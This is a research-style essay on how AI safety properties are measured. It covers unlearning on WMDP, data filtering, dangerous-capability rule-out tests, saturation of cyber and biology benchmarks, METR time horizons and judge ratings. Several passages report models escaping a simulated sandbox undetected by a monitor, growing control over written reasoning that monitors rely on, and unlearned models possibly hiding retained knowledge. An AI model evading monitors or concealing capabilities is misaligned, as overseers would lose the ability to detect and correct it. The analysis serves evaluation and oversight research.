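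Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehavior are weakening, some faster than expected. In one of AISI's tests, researchers told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of episodes, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all episodes. These figures measure what the model can do when instructed, and are little evidence of how often it would try unprompted. But they show that the absence of alarms is weaker evidence of good behavior for Mythos 5.2 than for earlier models.

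## Multiple-choice accuracy at chance after knowledge removal

Developers can also try to take dangerous knowledge out of a model, so that users can get little of it even if the model's refusals fail. Unlearning is extra training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model and leave the rest intact. Researchers usually judge it with a multiple-choice test and count the removal as a success when accuracy falls to the level of guessing.

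Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced the standard test. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and the test has 4,157 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. The questions cover knowledge that is close to the hazardous kind, such as precursors and components, so that publishing them does little harm. (The version described in *ICCU* (2026) is smaller, with 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.)

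Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. Their unlearning method pushes a model's internal activity on hazardous text toward that of a novice. It reduced two open models' accuracy on biology and cybersecurity to close to 25 percent, while lowering their MMLU scores by only 1.5 and 3.9 points.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. Its accuracy on four-option questions is

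p = k + (1 − k)/4,

which gives

k = (p − 0.25)/0.75.

Applied to Li and colleagues' results, the correction gives:

| Model and subject | Accuracy | Share of answers known |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, biology | 65.5%, then 29.3% | 54%, then 6% |
| Zephyr-7B, cybersecurity | 42.9%, then 24.9% | 24%, then 0% |
| Yi-34B, biology | 76.3%, then 30.9% | 68%, then 8% |
| Yi-34B, cybersecurity | 45.8%, then 29.2% | 28%, then 6% |

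After correction for guessing, Zephyr's original cybersecurity score was only about 25 percent, so an 18-point drop in raw accuracy was enough to reach the floor. The correction is crude because it treats knowledge as all or nothing. A model that can always rule out two of the four options and guesses between the other two scores 50 percent, which the formula converts to knowledge of a third of the answers.

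On 1,273 questions, guessing gives a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, so any score from about 22.6 to 27.4 percent is consistent with guessing. A model that knows 40 of the answers and guesses the rest would still score in that range about half the time.

Item response theory handles guessing with a third parameter, c, which is the probability that a model with no relevant ability passes the item:

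P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

With c = 0, this is the two-parameter curve. With four options, c is about 0.25, and the curve flattens out at 25 percent instead of zero. For an item with a = 1, guessing lowers the Fisher information from 0.25 to 0.15 at the item's own difficulty, and from 0.018 to 0.0009 four units below it. In that lower region, where unlearning researchers are trying to measure ability, about 20 four-option questions provide as much information as one question that nobody could guess.

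### Scores below 25 percent

The three-parameter curve never goes below c, and the guessing correction turns negative for scores below c. Yet a model can score well below 25 percent, and ignorance is then a poor explanation. On 1,273 questions, a score of 10 percent is 12 standard errors below what guessing would give. If the model recognizes the right answer to a share k of the questions, always avoids it, and guesses on the rest, then p = (1 − k)/4 and k = 1 − 4p. Under these assumptions, a model that scores 10 percent recognizes the right answer to 60 percent of the questions.

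Some papers nevertheless treat lower accuracy as better, even below chance. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) treats lower WMDP accuracy as stronger unlearning, and *EvoMU* (2026) uses one minus accuracy as its forgetting score. A model with no relevant knowledge would score 0.75 on that measure, while a model that recognizes and avoids the correct answer on 60 percent of questions and guesses on the rest would score 0.90. It would be more sensible to minimize the distance from 25 percent in either direction.

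A score below chance can have more mundane causes. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest option scores 46 percent on the biology questions. A model that had learned only to avoid the longest option would score about 18 percent, and that score would reflect the length of the answers rather than any knowledge of biology.

Refusal can also lower accuracy. *Leak@k* (2025) describes a version of the biology test with a fifth option for admitting to not knowing the answer. The original model chose it 12.4 percent of the time, a model unlearned with RMU 62.5 percent, and one unlearned with another method, NPO, 94.2 percent. (RMU, which later papers credit to Li and colleagues, scrambles a model's internal activity on unwanted text.) The NPO model's accuracy on this version therefore can't exceed 6 percent, regardless of how much knowledge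 it retains. The standard test avoids this problem by comparing only the four answer letters.

### What else produces a chance score

On a four-option test with a balanced answer key, a model that always answers B scores about 25 percent. A knowledgeable model scores about the same if the questions it receives are garbled. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) used a similar method on 68 models of 0.5 to 236 billion parameters, corrupting the numerical form of the prompt. Accuracy fell to about 25 percent for every model, regardless of how much knowledge the model started with.

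*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered cybersecurity accuracy from 43.1 to 26.5 percent by redirecting the model's internal activity while it ran. This left the weights unchanged, so someone with a copy of them could run the model without the redirection.

Once several methods reach the floor, the test can't rank them. *SAUL* (2026) tuned every method to score near chance, and the WMDP averages differed by less than half a point. The same models' MMLU scores ranged from 41 to 54 percent, so one method had done far more damage than the others.

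Even a perfect removal may not lower accuracy to 25 percent. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reviewed 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 tested harmless knowledge. If a model that started at 58 percent kept its ability on those 20 and guessed on the others, it would score 30 percent. By this estimate, a model that scores 25 percent has lost, or is hiding, some knowledge it was supposed to keep.

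Researchers remove WMDP knowledge by training on a "forget corpus" of hazardous texts, but *SHRED* (2026) reports that only 46 percent of the correct cybersecurity answers share even one distinctive keyword with that corpus, and many of those matches are coincidences. Forgetting the corpus alone shouldn't bring the score down to chance.

### Retraining on other facts

Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in the unlearned models. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity did only slightly better than guessing. An automated attack that extracted answers from the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps. In 2024 this seemed decent evidence that the knowledge had been removed.

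*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) gives examples in which an unlearned model wrote uninformative answers, but after a little more training wrote answers that a language-model judge scored about as highly as the original model's. These examples don't show whether the extra training uncovered knowledge the model still had or taught it again.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. They made a model unlearn facts that were unrelated to one another, retrained it on 628 of them, and measured its accuracy on 157 others. Learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so any accuracy that returns on the held-out facts must come from knowledge still in the weights. As a check, they ran the same retraining with invented birthdays on a model that had never seen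 any of them, and its accuracy reached at most 31.2 percent.

The study tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, using dates of historical events, MMLU questions and a subset of WMDP without near-duplicates. After retraining, the unlearned models regained at least 88 percent of the accuracy of the original model given the same retraining, for knowledge learned in the original training.

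That 88 percent is a ratio of raw accuracies, so it slightly overstates the recovery. If the original model scores 60 percent, an unlearned model that regains nothing and scores 25 percent by guessing has a ratio of 42 percent. A ratio of 88 percent means a score of 52.8 percent, and subtracting the 25 points for guessing from both scores gives a recovery of 79 percent, so most of the knowledge was still there.

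The result was different for the invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had first taught the model in a separate round of training. Two of the three methods kept the ratio below 35 percent. If the original model scored 90 percent, that means accuracy below 31.5 percent, about what the model that had never seen the birthdays reached. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added late are stored less deeply and are easier to erase. If so, tests on planted facts overstate how durable unlearning is.

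Later work has mostly reached the same conclusion. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of several well-known unlearning methods kept the biology knowledge from returning when the models were retrained.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared 12 unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B and gave 11 of the resulting models a fixed amount of retraining. RMU's model regained 27 points on WMDP. The original accuracy must have been about 56 to 61 percent, judging by how far other methods had to lower it to reach chance, so the model regained nearly all the accuracy it had lost.

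Among the models that regained the least in the tests, three had barely changed in the first place and had nothing to regain. Three others scored at chance and gained at most 1.2 points, but their general abilities had collapsed too. Low recovery therefore did not identify the safest models, and tests of recovery should also measure general ability.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered the knowledge out of the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8 to 9 percent of documents.

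Three language models that saw only the answer options scored 50 to 55 percent on the biology part of WMDP, so O'Brien and colleagues also set aside the 405 questions that all three got right. In a separate "cloze" version, the model never sees the options together. The evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own, adjusts it for length, and takes the most probable answer as the model's choice.

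| Questions | Unfiltered model | Strongly filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| 405 answerable without the question | 73% | 49% |
| The other 868 | 43% | 35% |
| Cloze version, 1,076 questions | 36% | 24% |

The filtered model seems able to answer about 13 percent of the questions from knowledge based on the middle row, and none based on the last. The cloze result is probably more accurate, since a model that compares options can still use clues in their wording.

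Multiple-choice accuracy also gave a misleading ranking of the methods. Before any retraining, models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method, scored closer to chance than filtered models did. Further training on Wikipedia text with no hazardous content quickly undid the circuit breaking but left the filtered models unchanged. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of retraining on biology texts, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

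(Ignorance has limits as a safeguard. The filtered models answered well when the relevant passage was in the prompt.)

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports another method that works during the original training. It steers the unwanted knowledge into designated parameters, and it too resisted retraining better than unlearning applied after the original training.

### Probabilities and written answers

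*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and compared removing whole documents with removing individual medical tokens. The largest models scored around chance on two medical exams with either kind of filter.

Loss on medical text clearly separated document filtering from token filtering. After document filtering, the model predicted such text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. After token filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth. Token filtering also made correct written answers to medical questions about ten times rarer, while document filtering had a milder effect.

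Scores on written answers have a floor near zero because a whole explanation is almost impossible to guess. But gibberish also scores zero, and the NPO model in *Leak@k* often produced gibberish.

Perplexity can also be worse than chance. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that spread its probability evenly across them would have a perplexity of about 128,000. In Ataee and Triantafillou's tests, several methods multiplied perplexity on the forget corpus by 10^30 or more, so the resulting models gave the true text far less probability than a uniform guess would.

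One model, trained with DPO, kept about nine tenths of its original WMDP accuracy. It was extremely unlikely to write the hazardous passages but could still pick out the right answers. The probability a model assigns to such passages is therefore most useful when compared with that of a model that never learned the subject. This measure also leaves out the wrong options, which make multiple-choice scores so hard to predict from scale.

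### How much retraining it takes

Evaluators can also measure how much retraining it takes to restore the lost performance. Like the price of a first successful jailbreak, this amount has no upper limit.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested a method that filters out medical documents and, every 50 training steps, takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They counted the medical tokens a model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. The table gives these counts in millions. On question sets, they tracked the probability of the correct answer because accuracy in small models can stay near chance.

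| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, DETER lasted 20 times as long as document filtering, and its advantage grew with each increase in size. It is still fragile in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01 percent of the roughly 20 billion the largest model trained on.

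Document filtering lasted for 0.10 million tokens here and up to 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two counts are not comparable because the studies used different endpoints. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the loss on medical papers had recovered, which a model can probably achieve partly by picking up the style of such papers. O'Brien and colleagues tracked correct answers, on another subject and with a larger model.

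Deeb and Roger raise a more basic objection, which is that we can't tell from a number of steps or tokens whether the knowledge was hidden or gone, because nobody knows how long a model without the knowledge would take to learn it. Glarou and Jaggi partly address this by dividing each result by the figure for a filtered model of the same size. In their tests, undoing RMU applied on top of filtering took only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as undoing the filtering alone, so RMU added little.

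In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of protein sequences without viral proteins. They found that restoring the lost performance cost $47 to $79 in computing time at 3 billion parameters, and less for smaller models. They put the cost of reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter at under $100. Their estimate treats the 10,000 steps as enough to undo the filter, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present those steps as the extent of the resistance they observed.

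Any such price is an upper limit, since a better procedure might be cheaper, and it covers only computing. Maiwald and colleagues assume that a suitable set of texts is already available, but O'Brien and colleagues expect the texts to be the main obstacle, possibly requiring tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert work.

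## Dangerous-capability tests that go from no passes to full marks

Before releasing a model, developers use low scores to argue that it can't yet do something dangerous, much as unlearning researchers treat a chance score as a sign that knowledge is gone. Anthropic calls a test with this purpose a rule-out evaluation. If a model misses the target, Anthropic concludes that it lacks the capability, but reaching the target means only that the test can no longer rule the capability out. To show that a model does have the capability, Anthropic uses "rule-in" tests with higher targets.

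Bayes' rule shows when a low score is reassuring:

odds of danger after a fail = odds before × (share of dangerous models that fail)/(share of harmless models that fail).

Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous.

| Test | Dangerous models that fail | Harmless models that fail | Chance of danger after a fail | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well placed | 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 52% |
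| Too hard | 70% | 100% | 7% | 100% |
| Too easy | 0% | 2% | 0% | 10% |

If a test is too hard, failing it is little evidence that a model is safe, and models first pass only once they are already dangerous, so the test gives no early warning. If it is too easy, almost every model passes, and a pass leaves an evaluator's initial 10 percent estimate that a model is dangerous almost unchanged. A good rule-out test has to be easier than the dangerous task, so models will normally saturate it before they become dangerous.

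The argument also assumes that models fail because they can't do the task. On a 60-question test of hands-on biology knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent, well below the experts' 80 percent, but it had declined to answer many of the questions fully. When OpenAI counted those refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90 percent, above the experts' result. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a cautious upper bound.

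### Claude Opus 4.6 runs out of tests

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to capability thresholds. Anthropic reported saturation in three areas in the system card.

| Area | Wording in the card | Main basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | "saturated most of our automated evaluations" | A survey of 16 staff |
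| Biology | "largely saturated and no longer provide meaningful signal for rule-out" | Trials with human participants, and expert red-teaming |
| Cybersecurity | "saturated all of our current cyber evaluations" | No formal threshold to rule out |

The claim that the cyber tests are saturated rests on scores of about 100 percent on Cybench and 66 percent on CyberGym, a set of tasks about real software flaws. The Cybench score counts a task as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds on 15 percent of its attempts at each task would score about 99 percent. A third of the CyberGym tasks remained unsolved, so that test could presumably still have registered an improvement. It was saturated only in the looser sense that its score was no longer reassuring.

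A model would cross the threshold for AI research if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely for Anthropic. The company asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the last five, some of whose other answers seemed inconsistent. All five either had been thinking of a different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and Anthropic reported the result as 0 of 16.

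The follow-up was reasonable, but it could only lower the number of yes answers. Some of the eleven who said no may also have misread the question, and Anthropic doesn't report following up with them.

In one automated test, by contrast, Opus 4.6 sped up low-level code 427-fold using an experimental scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools). Anthropic had set the threshold at 300-fold, which it equated with 40 hours of expert work. The experimental scaffold more than doubled the standard scaffold's result, so the standard result must have been below about 214-fold. Whether the model crossed the threshold therefore depended on the scaffold. Anthropic called its case for ruling out the dangerous capability "more tenuous than for any previous model".

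The biology decision relied on trials that compared people with and without access to the model. In one, 20 molecular biologists planned new laboratory workflows. Those with access scored about twice as high as the others, but the graders did not generally consider any plan likely to succeed. In another, PhD-level experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18, with fewer failures indicating a more dangerous model.

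| Model assisting the experts | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

Anthropic notes that the different time limits may explain some of the variation in results, and they could explain the whole order, since failures fall with every extra day. Anthropic had also lowered its alarm threshold from 4.5 failures to 1.8 after consulting experts. Opus 4.6 was on the safe side of both thresholds, but the change more than doubled its margin. Trials like these are closer to the real danger than a quiz is, and their results still have room to change. But they are slow and small, and their results depend on choices such as how many days participants get.

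### A perfect score on ExploitBench

In cybersecurity, models went from partial scores to full marks within months. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 percent, according to OpenAI, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

A model can get full marks while often failing on single attempts, because it gets five attempts at each flaw and full credit if any of them succeeds completely. Suppose each attempt had an independent 60 percent chance of success on every flaw. The model would succeed on a given flaw within five attempts 99 percent of the time, and it would get a perfect score on all 41 flaws about two times in three.

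Astra's prior exposure to old vulnerabilities may also have inflated the score, according to OpenAI. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but recalled a different published flaw and used it to take control.

OpenAI therefore built a fresh version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra ran code of its own choosing on the target far more often than Sol did, while writing far less text. Astra also found and used two zero-days, flaws still unknown to the software's maintainers, which is hard to explain by memory. The fresh set confirms that Astra is much stronger than Sol, but with only 20 flaws it would soon reach its own ceiling. A model that solved all 20 could still fail on up to 14 percent of similar flaws.

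Two other tests still had room. On ExploitGym, where only a complete attack counts, Astra succeeded 42.4 percent of the time and Sol 30.3 percent. FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware, sorted by difficulty, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
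| Elite | 0% | 0% |

(The labels evidently don't measure what is hard for a model, since Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.)

The zeros in the last row are weak evidence of safety. With only seven elite challenges, a model that solves a third of such problems would still fail all seven about 6 percent of the time. Irregular, a security lab, also saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets. Yet in OpenAI's trials, Astra built a working attack on the official release of a widely used, hardened browser in 41 hours, and one on a hardened operating system in 12 hours. It had web access and up to 64 helper agents, whereas Irregular tested it without the public internet. The targets also differed, so the results don't strictly conflict, but the zero in Irregular's tests did not hold in OpenAI's.

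### Credit for partial progress

ExploitBench was more informative as scores rose because it gives partial credit. Graders check 16 capability flags in five tiers, from reaching the faulty code, through crashing the program and reading its memory, to running arbitrary code. Earlier results in Developments Today's *Benchmarking a more dangerous capability frontier* show how much a pass-or-fail score would have missed.

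| Model | Flaws fully exploited, of 41 | Pass-or-fail score | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 5% | 34% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 21 | 51% | 62% |

If full exploits earned all 16 flags, GPT-5.5 averaged about five flags on the 39 flaws it did not fully exploit. It would have looked almost harmless on a pass-or-fail test, even though it could already complete the early stages of many attacks. OpenAI's next two flagship models scored 78.5 and 100 percent under slightly more generous scoring.

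Partial credit doesn't predict how soon full success will follow. The flags are not equal steps, and a model may crash a program many times without getting closer to controlling it. Models can also skip milestones or take a route the designers never considered, as Astra did when it switched to another flaw. The stages work best as a warning that a model has started to make progress.

For tasks that don't divide into stages, an evaluator can use a continuous score. One of OpenAI's biology tests asks a model to predict how well altered virus shells will package their cargo, and scores the predictions by their rank correlation with laboratory results. A simple baseline scores 0.288, and OpenAI's provisional passing threshold is 0.600. Sol scored 0.529 and its successor, Astra, scored 0.528. Both models fail, but the continuous scores also show that Astra is no closer to passing than Sol.

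### Zeros and near-zeros that mislead

Another of OpenAI's biology tests shows that a score of zero can be misleading. The model saw five candidate proteins, exactly one of which bound to its target. Astra scored 0.0 percent, against a threshold of 30 percent. Picking one candidate at random would give the right answer 20 percent of the time, so lack of knowledge can't explain the result. OpenAI had not told the model how many of the five would bind. If the grader required the exact answer, a model that always named two would score zero however good its judgment was. Some earlier versions of the model had worked out the number from a setting whose name included "single_true". OpenAI has retired the test.

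Scores near zero also gave little notice of a change in models' control over their written reasoning. Monitors read that reasoning to catch misbehavior, so a model that could shape it could hide misbehavior from them. OpenAI tests for this by giving a model a problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase letters, and treats a rising success rate as an early warning.

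| System card | Model | Length of reasoning | Instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.2% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.3% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.5 Thinking | 750–1,250 tokens | 1.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 750–1,250 tokens | 16.1% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 750–1,250 tokens | 60.9% |

In March, OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.4's better reasoning had probably not made it better at disguising its thoughts. Six months later, the company reported that Astra could follow complicated instructions through very long reasoning, and could write about a quiet room with a ceramic mug while answering a history question.

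The table's 0.3 and 60.9 percent come from different measures, so they don't establish a 200-fold rise. Ten thousand characters of English are roughly 2,500 tokens, more than twice the length used in September, and longer reasoning is harder to control. If a model had to succeed independently in every stretch of 1,000 tokens, 0.3 percent at the longer length would correspond to about 10 percent at the shorter one. The September figures also leave out the coding and tool-use tasks in the full test suite, though OpenAI says the results correlate closely with those of the full suite.

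The three September figures are comparable. In percentage points, the second step (45) was about three times as large as the first (14), which looks like a sudden acceleration. In log-odds, the steps were 2.4 and 2.1, so the rise was roughly steady. The dispute over emergent abilities involves the same ambiguity. A developer who had plotted log-odds would have had more reason to expect Astra's result.

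### METR's time horizon

A different approach is to measure how hard a task a model can manage. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses difficulty as the time a task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, and relies on estimates where it has no reliable times.
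2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the agent's time horizon.

If t is the human time, h the horizon and s the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−s·(log₂h − log₂t))).

The agent's probability of success is one half when the task's length, t, equals the agent's 50 percent horizon, h. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the log-odds of success by s. If s is 0.6, the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as its 50 percent horizon.

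The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people. An agent's success rate also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

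METR's newest values appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold a year.

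### When the longest tasks are solved

A time horizon has no maximum value, but the longest tasks in the test set limit how far it can be measured. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, 31 of which took people eight hours or more. A month later, METR (2026) described the larger set as "nearly saturated". In May, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

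If an agent solves 80 percent of 16-hour tasks and METR has no tasks longer than that, METR has to extend the curve beyond its data. The estimated horizon then depends almost entirely on how steeply the curve falls.

| Steepness s | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 42 hours |
| 0.6 | 79 hours |
| 0.4 | 177 hours |

If the agent solves every task, there is no finite best estimate, just as for a perfect scorer in item response theory.

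Small choices in the analysis therefore begin to matter. In a March note, METR (2026) says that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent but changed earlier ones less. Leaving out the public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 percent. Errors in the human completion times tend to inflate the strongest models' horizons, and METR suggests that correcting them might lower those horizons by about 30 percent, though anything from 0 to 60 percent was possible.

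The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human times, including those from failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is mostly because halving every recorded time would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. This could happen if METR gave its longest tasks to its fastest people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

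The same proportional increase in human time can make a task much harder for AI or barely harder, depending on the starting length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. While a model's horizon was between 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability could lengthen it a lot.

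METR's November update added much longer tasks, which raised the ceiling, and some that require judgment, which brought back a floor. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That is a real weakness in current models, but a count of zero can't show whether next year's models will be close to a useful design. Scoring the quality of each design would give a better indication.

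### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Instead of building ever longer tasks, an evaluator can join existing benchmarks into one scale. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It models a score on a benchmark as

score = 1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's general capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a its steepness. This is the two-parameter curve that researchers have applied to safety benchmarks, with a whole benchmark in place of a single item.

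Overlapping benchmarks extend the scale beyond the point where one of them saturates. Suppose an easy benchmark has D = 0 and a hard one has D = 4, both with a = 1. An older model with C = 2 scores 88 percent on the easy benchmark and 12 percent on the hard one. A newer model with C = 5 scores 99 and 73 percent. The models are only 11 points apart on the easy benchmark but 61 points apart on the hard one, where the three-unit difference in C is easier to measure. Because the older model was tested on both benchmarks, its scores determine how far apart they are in difficulty. The method fails only when the newest models reach the top of every benchmark in the collection, or when a single number is a poor summary of what they can do.

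Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, separate from Epoch's public leaderboard, and uses it to check whether progress is accelerating. The newer version of its policy sets the AI-research threshold at compressing two years of progress into one. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic found that the model's gains were above the earlier trend. It attributed this to causes other than AI-accelerated research and concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

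A threshold based on the speed of progress can't saturate as a quiz can, but it depends heavily on the scale used to measure ability. If models released in three successive years score 1, 2 and 4, the yearly gain has doubled. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the same models score 0, 1 and 2, and the gain is constant. Acceleration is an interaction between time and ability, and Loftus showed that a change of scale can create or remove interactions of this kind. A claim of acceleration therefore needs evidence from outside the index, such as measurements of how much faster researchers work.

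Outsiders have seen only part of that evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusual access but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Newsroom America reports that the study found a possible doubling of the pace of AI progress at the company. That appears to match the threshold, though the two may not measure quite the same thing.

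People also convert index scores into time horizons to estimate horizons longer than METR's tasks can measure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such conversions with the horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Gaps that large make the conversions a poor guide to what models can do in ordinary work. The gaps are weaker evidence against METR's original measurements, because METR uses self-contained tasks with clear criteria and has long warned that ordinary work is messier.

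### Treating saturation as an alarm

A saturated rule-out test is still useful. If an evaluator chose the test because harmless models fail it, the developer should stop assuming that a model is harmless once it passes. The developer can add safeguards first and then investigate whether the model is dangerous.

OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra before it had proof that the model had crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for models that can attack many well-protected systems without human help. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's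 access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all its work as an agent. The expert-led attacks on the browser and operating system then provided positive evidence, and on September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that evidence before acting, it would have spent more than three weeks developing a Critical model under weaker controls.

Anthropic maintained that Opus 4.6 was below the AI-research threshold, but still prepared the report on sabotage risk that its policy would have required if the model were above it. It had promised such reports for all frontier models more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance would not depend on a difficult judgment about each one.

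A developer that acts on a failed rule-out may be responding to a false alarm. In the table at the start of this section, even a pass on the well-placed test leaves a 48 percent chance that the model is harmless. An unnecessary risk report does little harm, but unnecessarily pausing training or withholding a release does a good deal. Once every new model passes the test, it also no longer separates models that need the existing safeguards from those that need stronger ones, so the developer must have a harder test ready for the next threshold.

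## Confidence and judge ratings at the ends of the scale

Many safety measures are ratings from a language model. The model may state its confidence in its own answer, or it may act as a judge and rate how harmful or suspicious another model's output is, often from 1 to 10. Developers use stated confidence to decide which answers a person should check, and they use judge ratings to decide which of an agent's actions to flag. Both kinds of rating tend to cluster at a few values, often near the top of the scale.

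### How often stated confidence reaches the top

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked five models, from the small Vicuna to GPT-4, to answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer. The ratings were mostly between 80 and 100 percent, usually in multiples of five, but the answers were correct much less often than the ratings implied. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, cite earlier work in which GPT-4 rated its confidence at 0.9 for half of all questions across 12 datasets.

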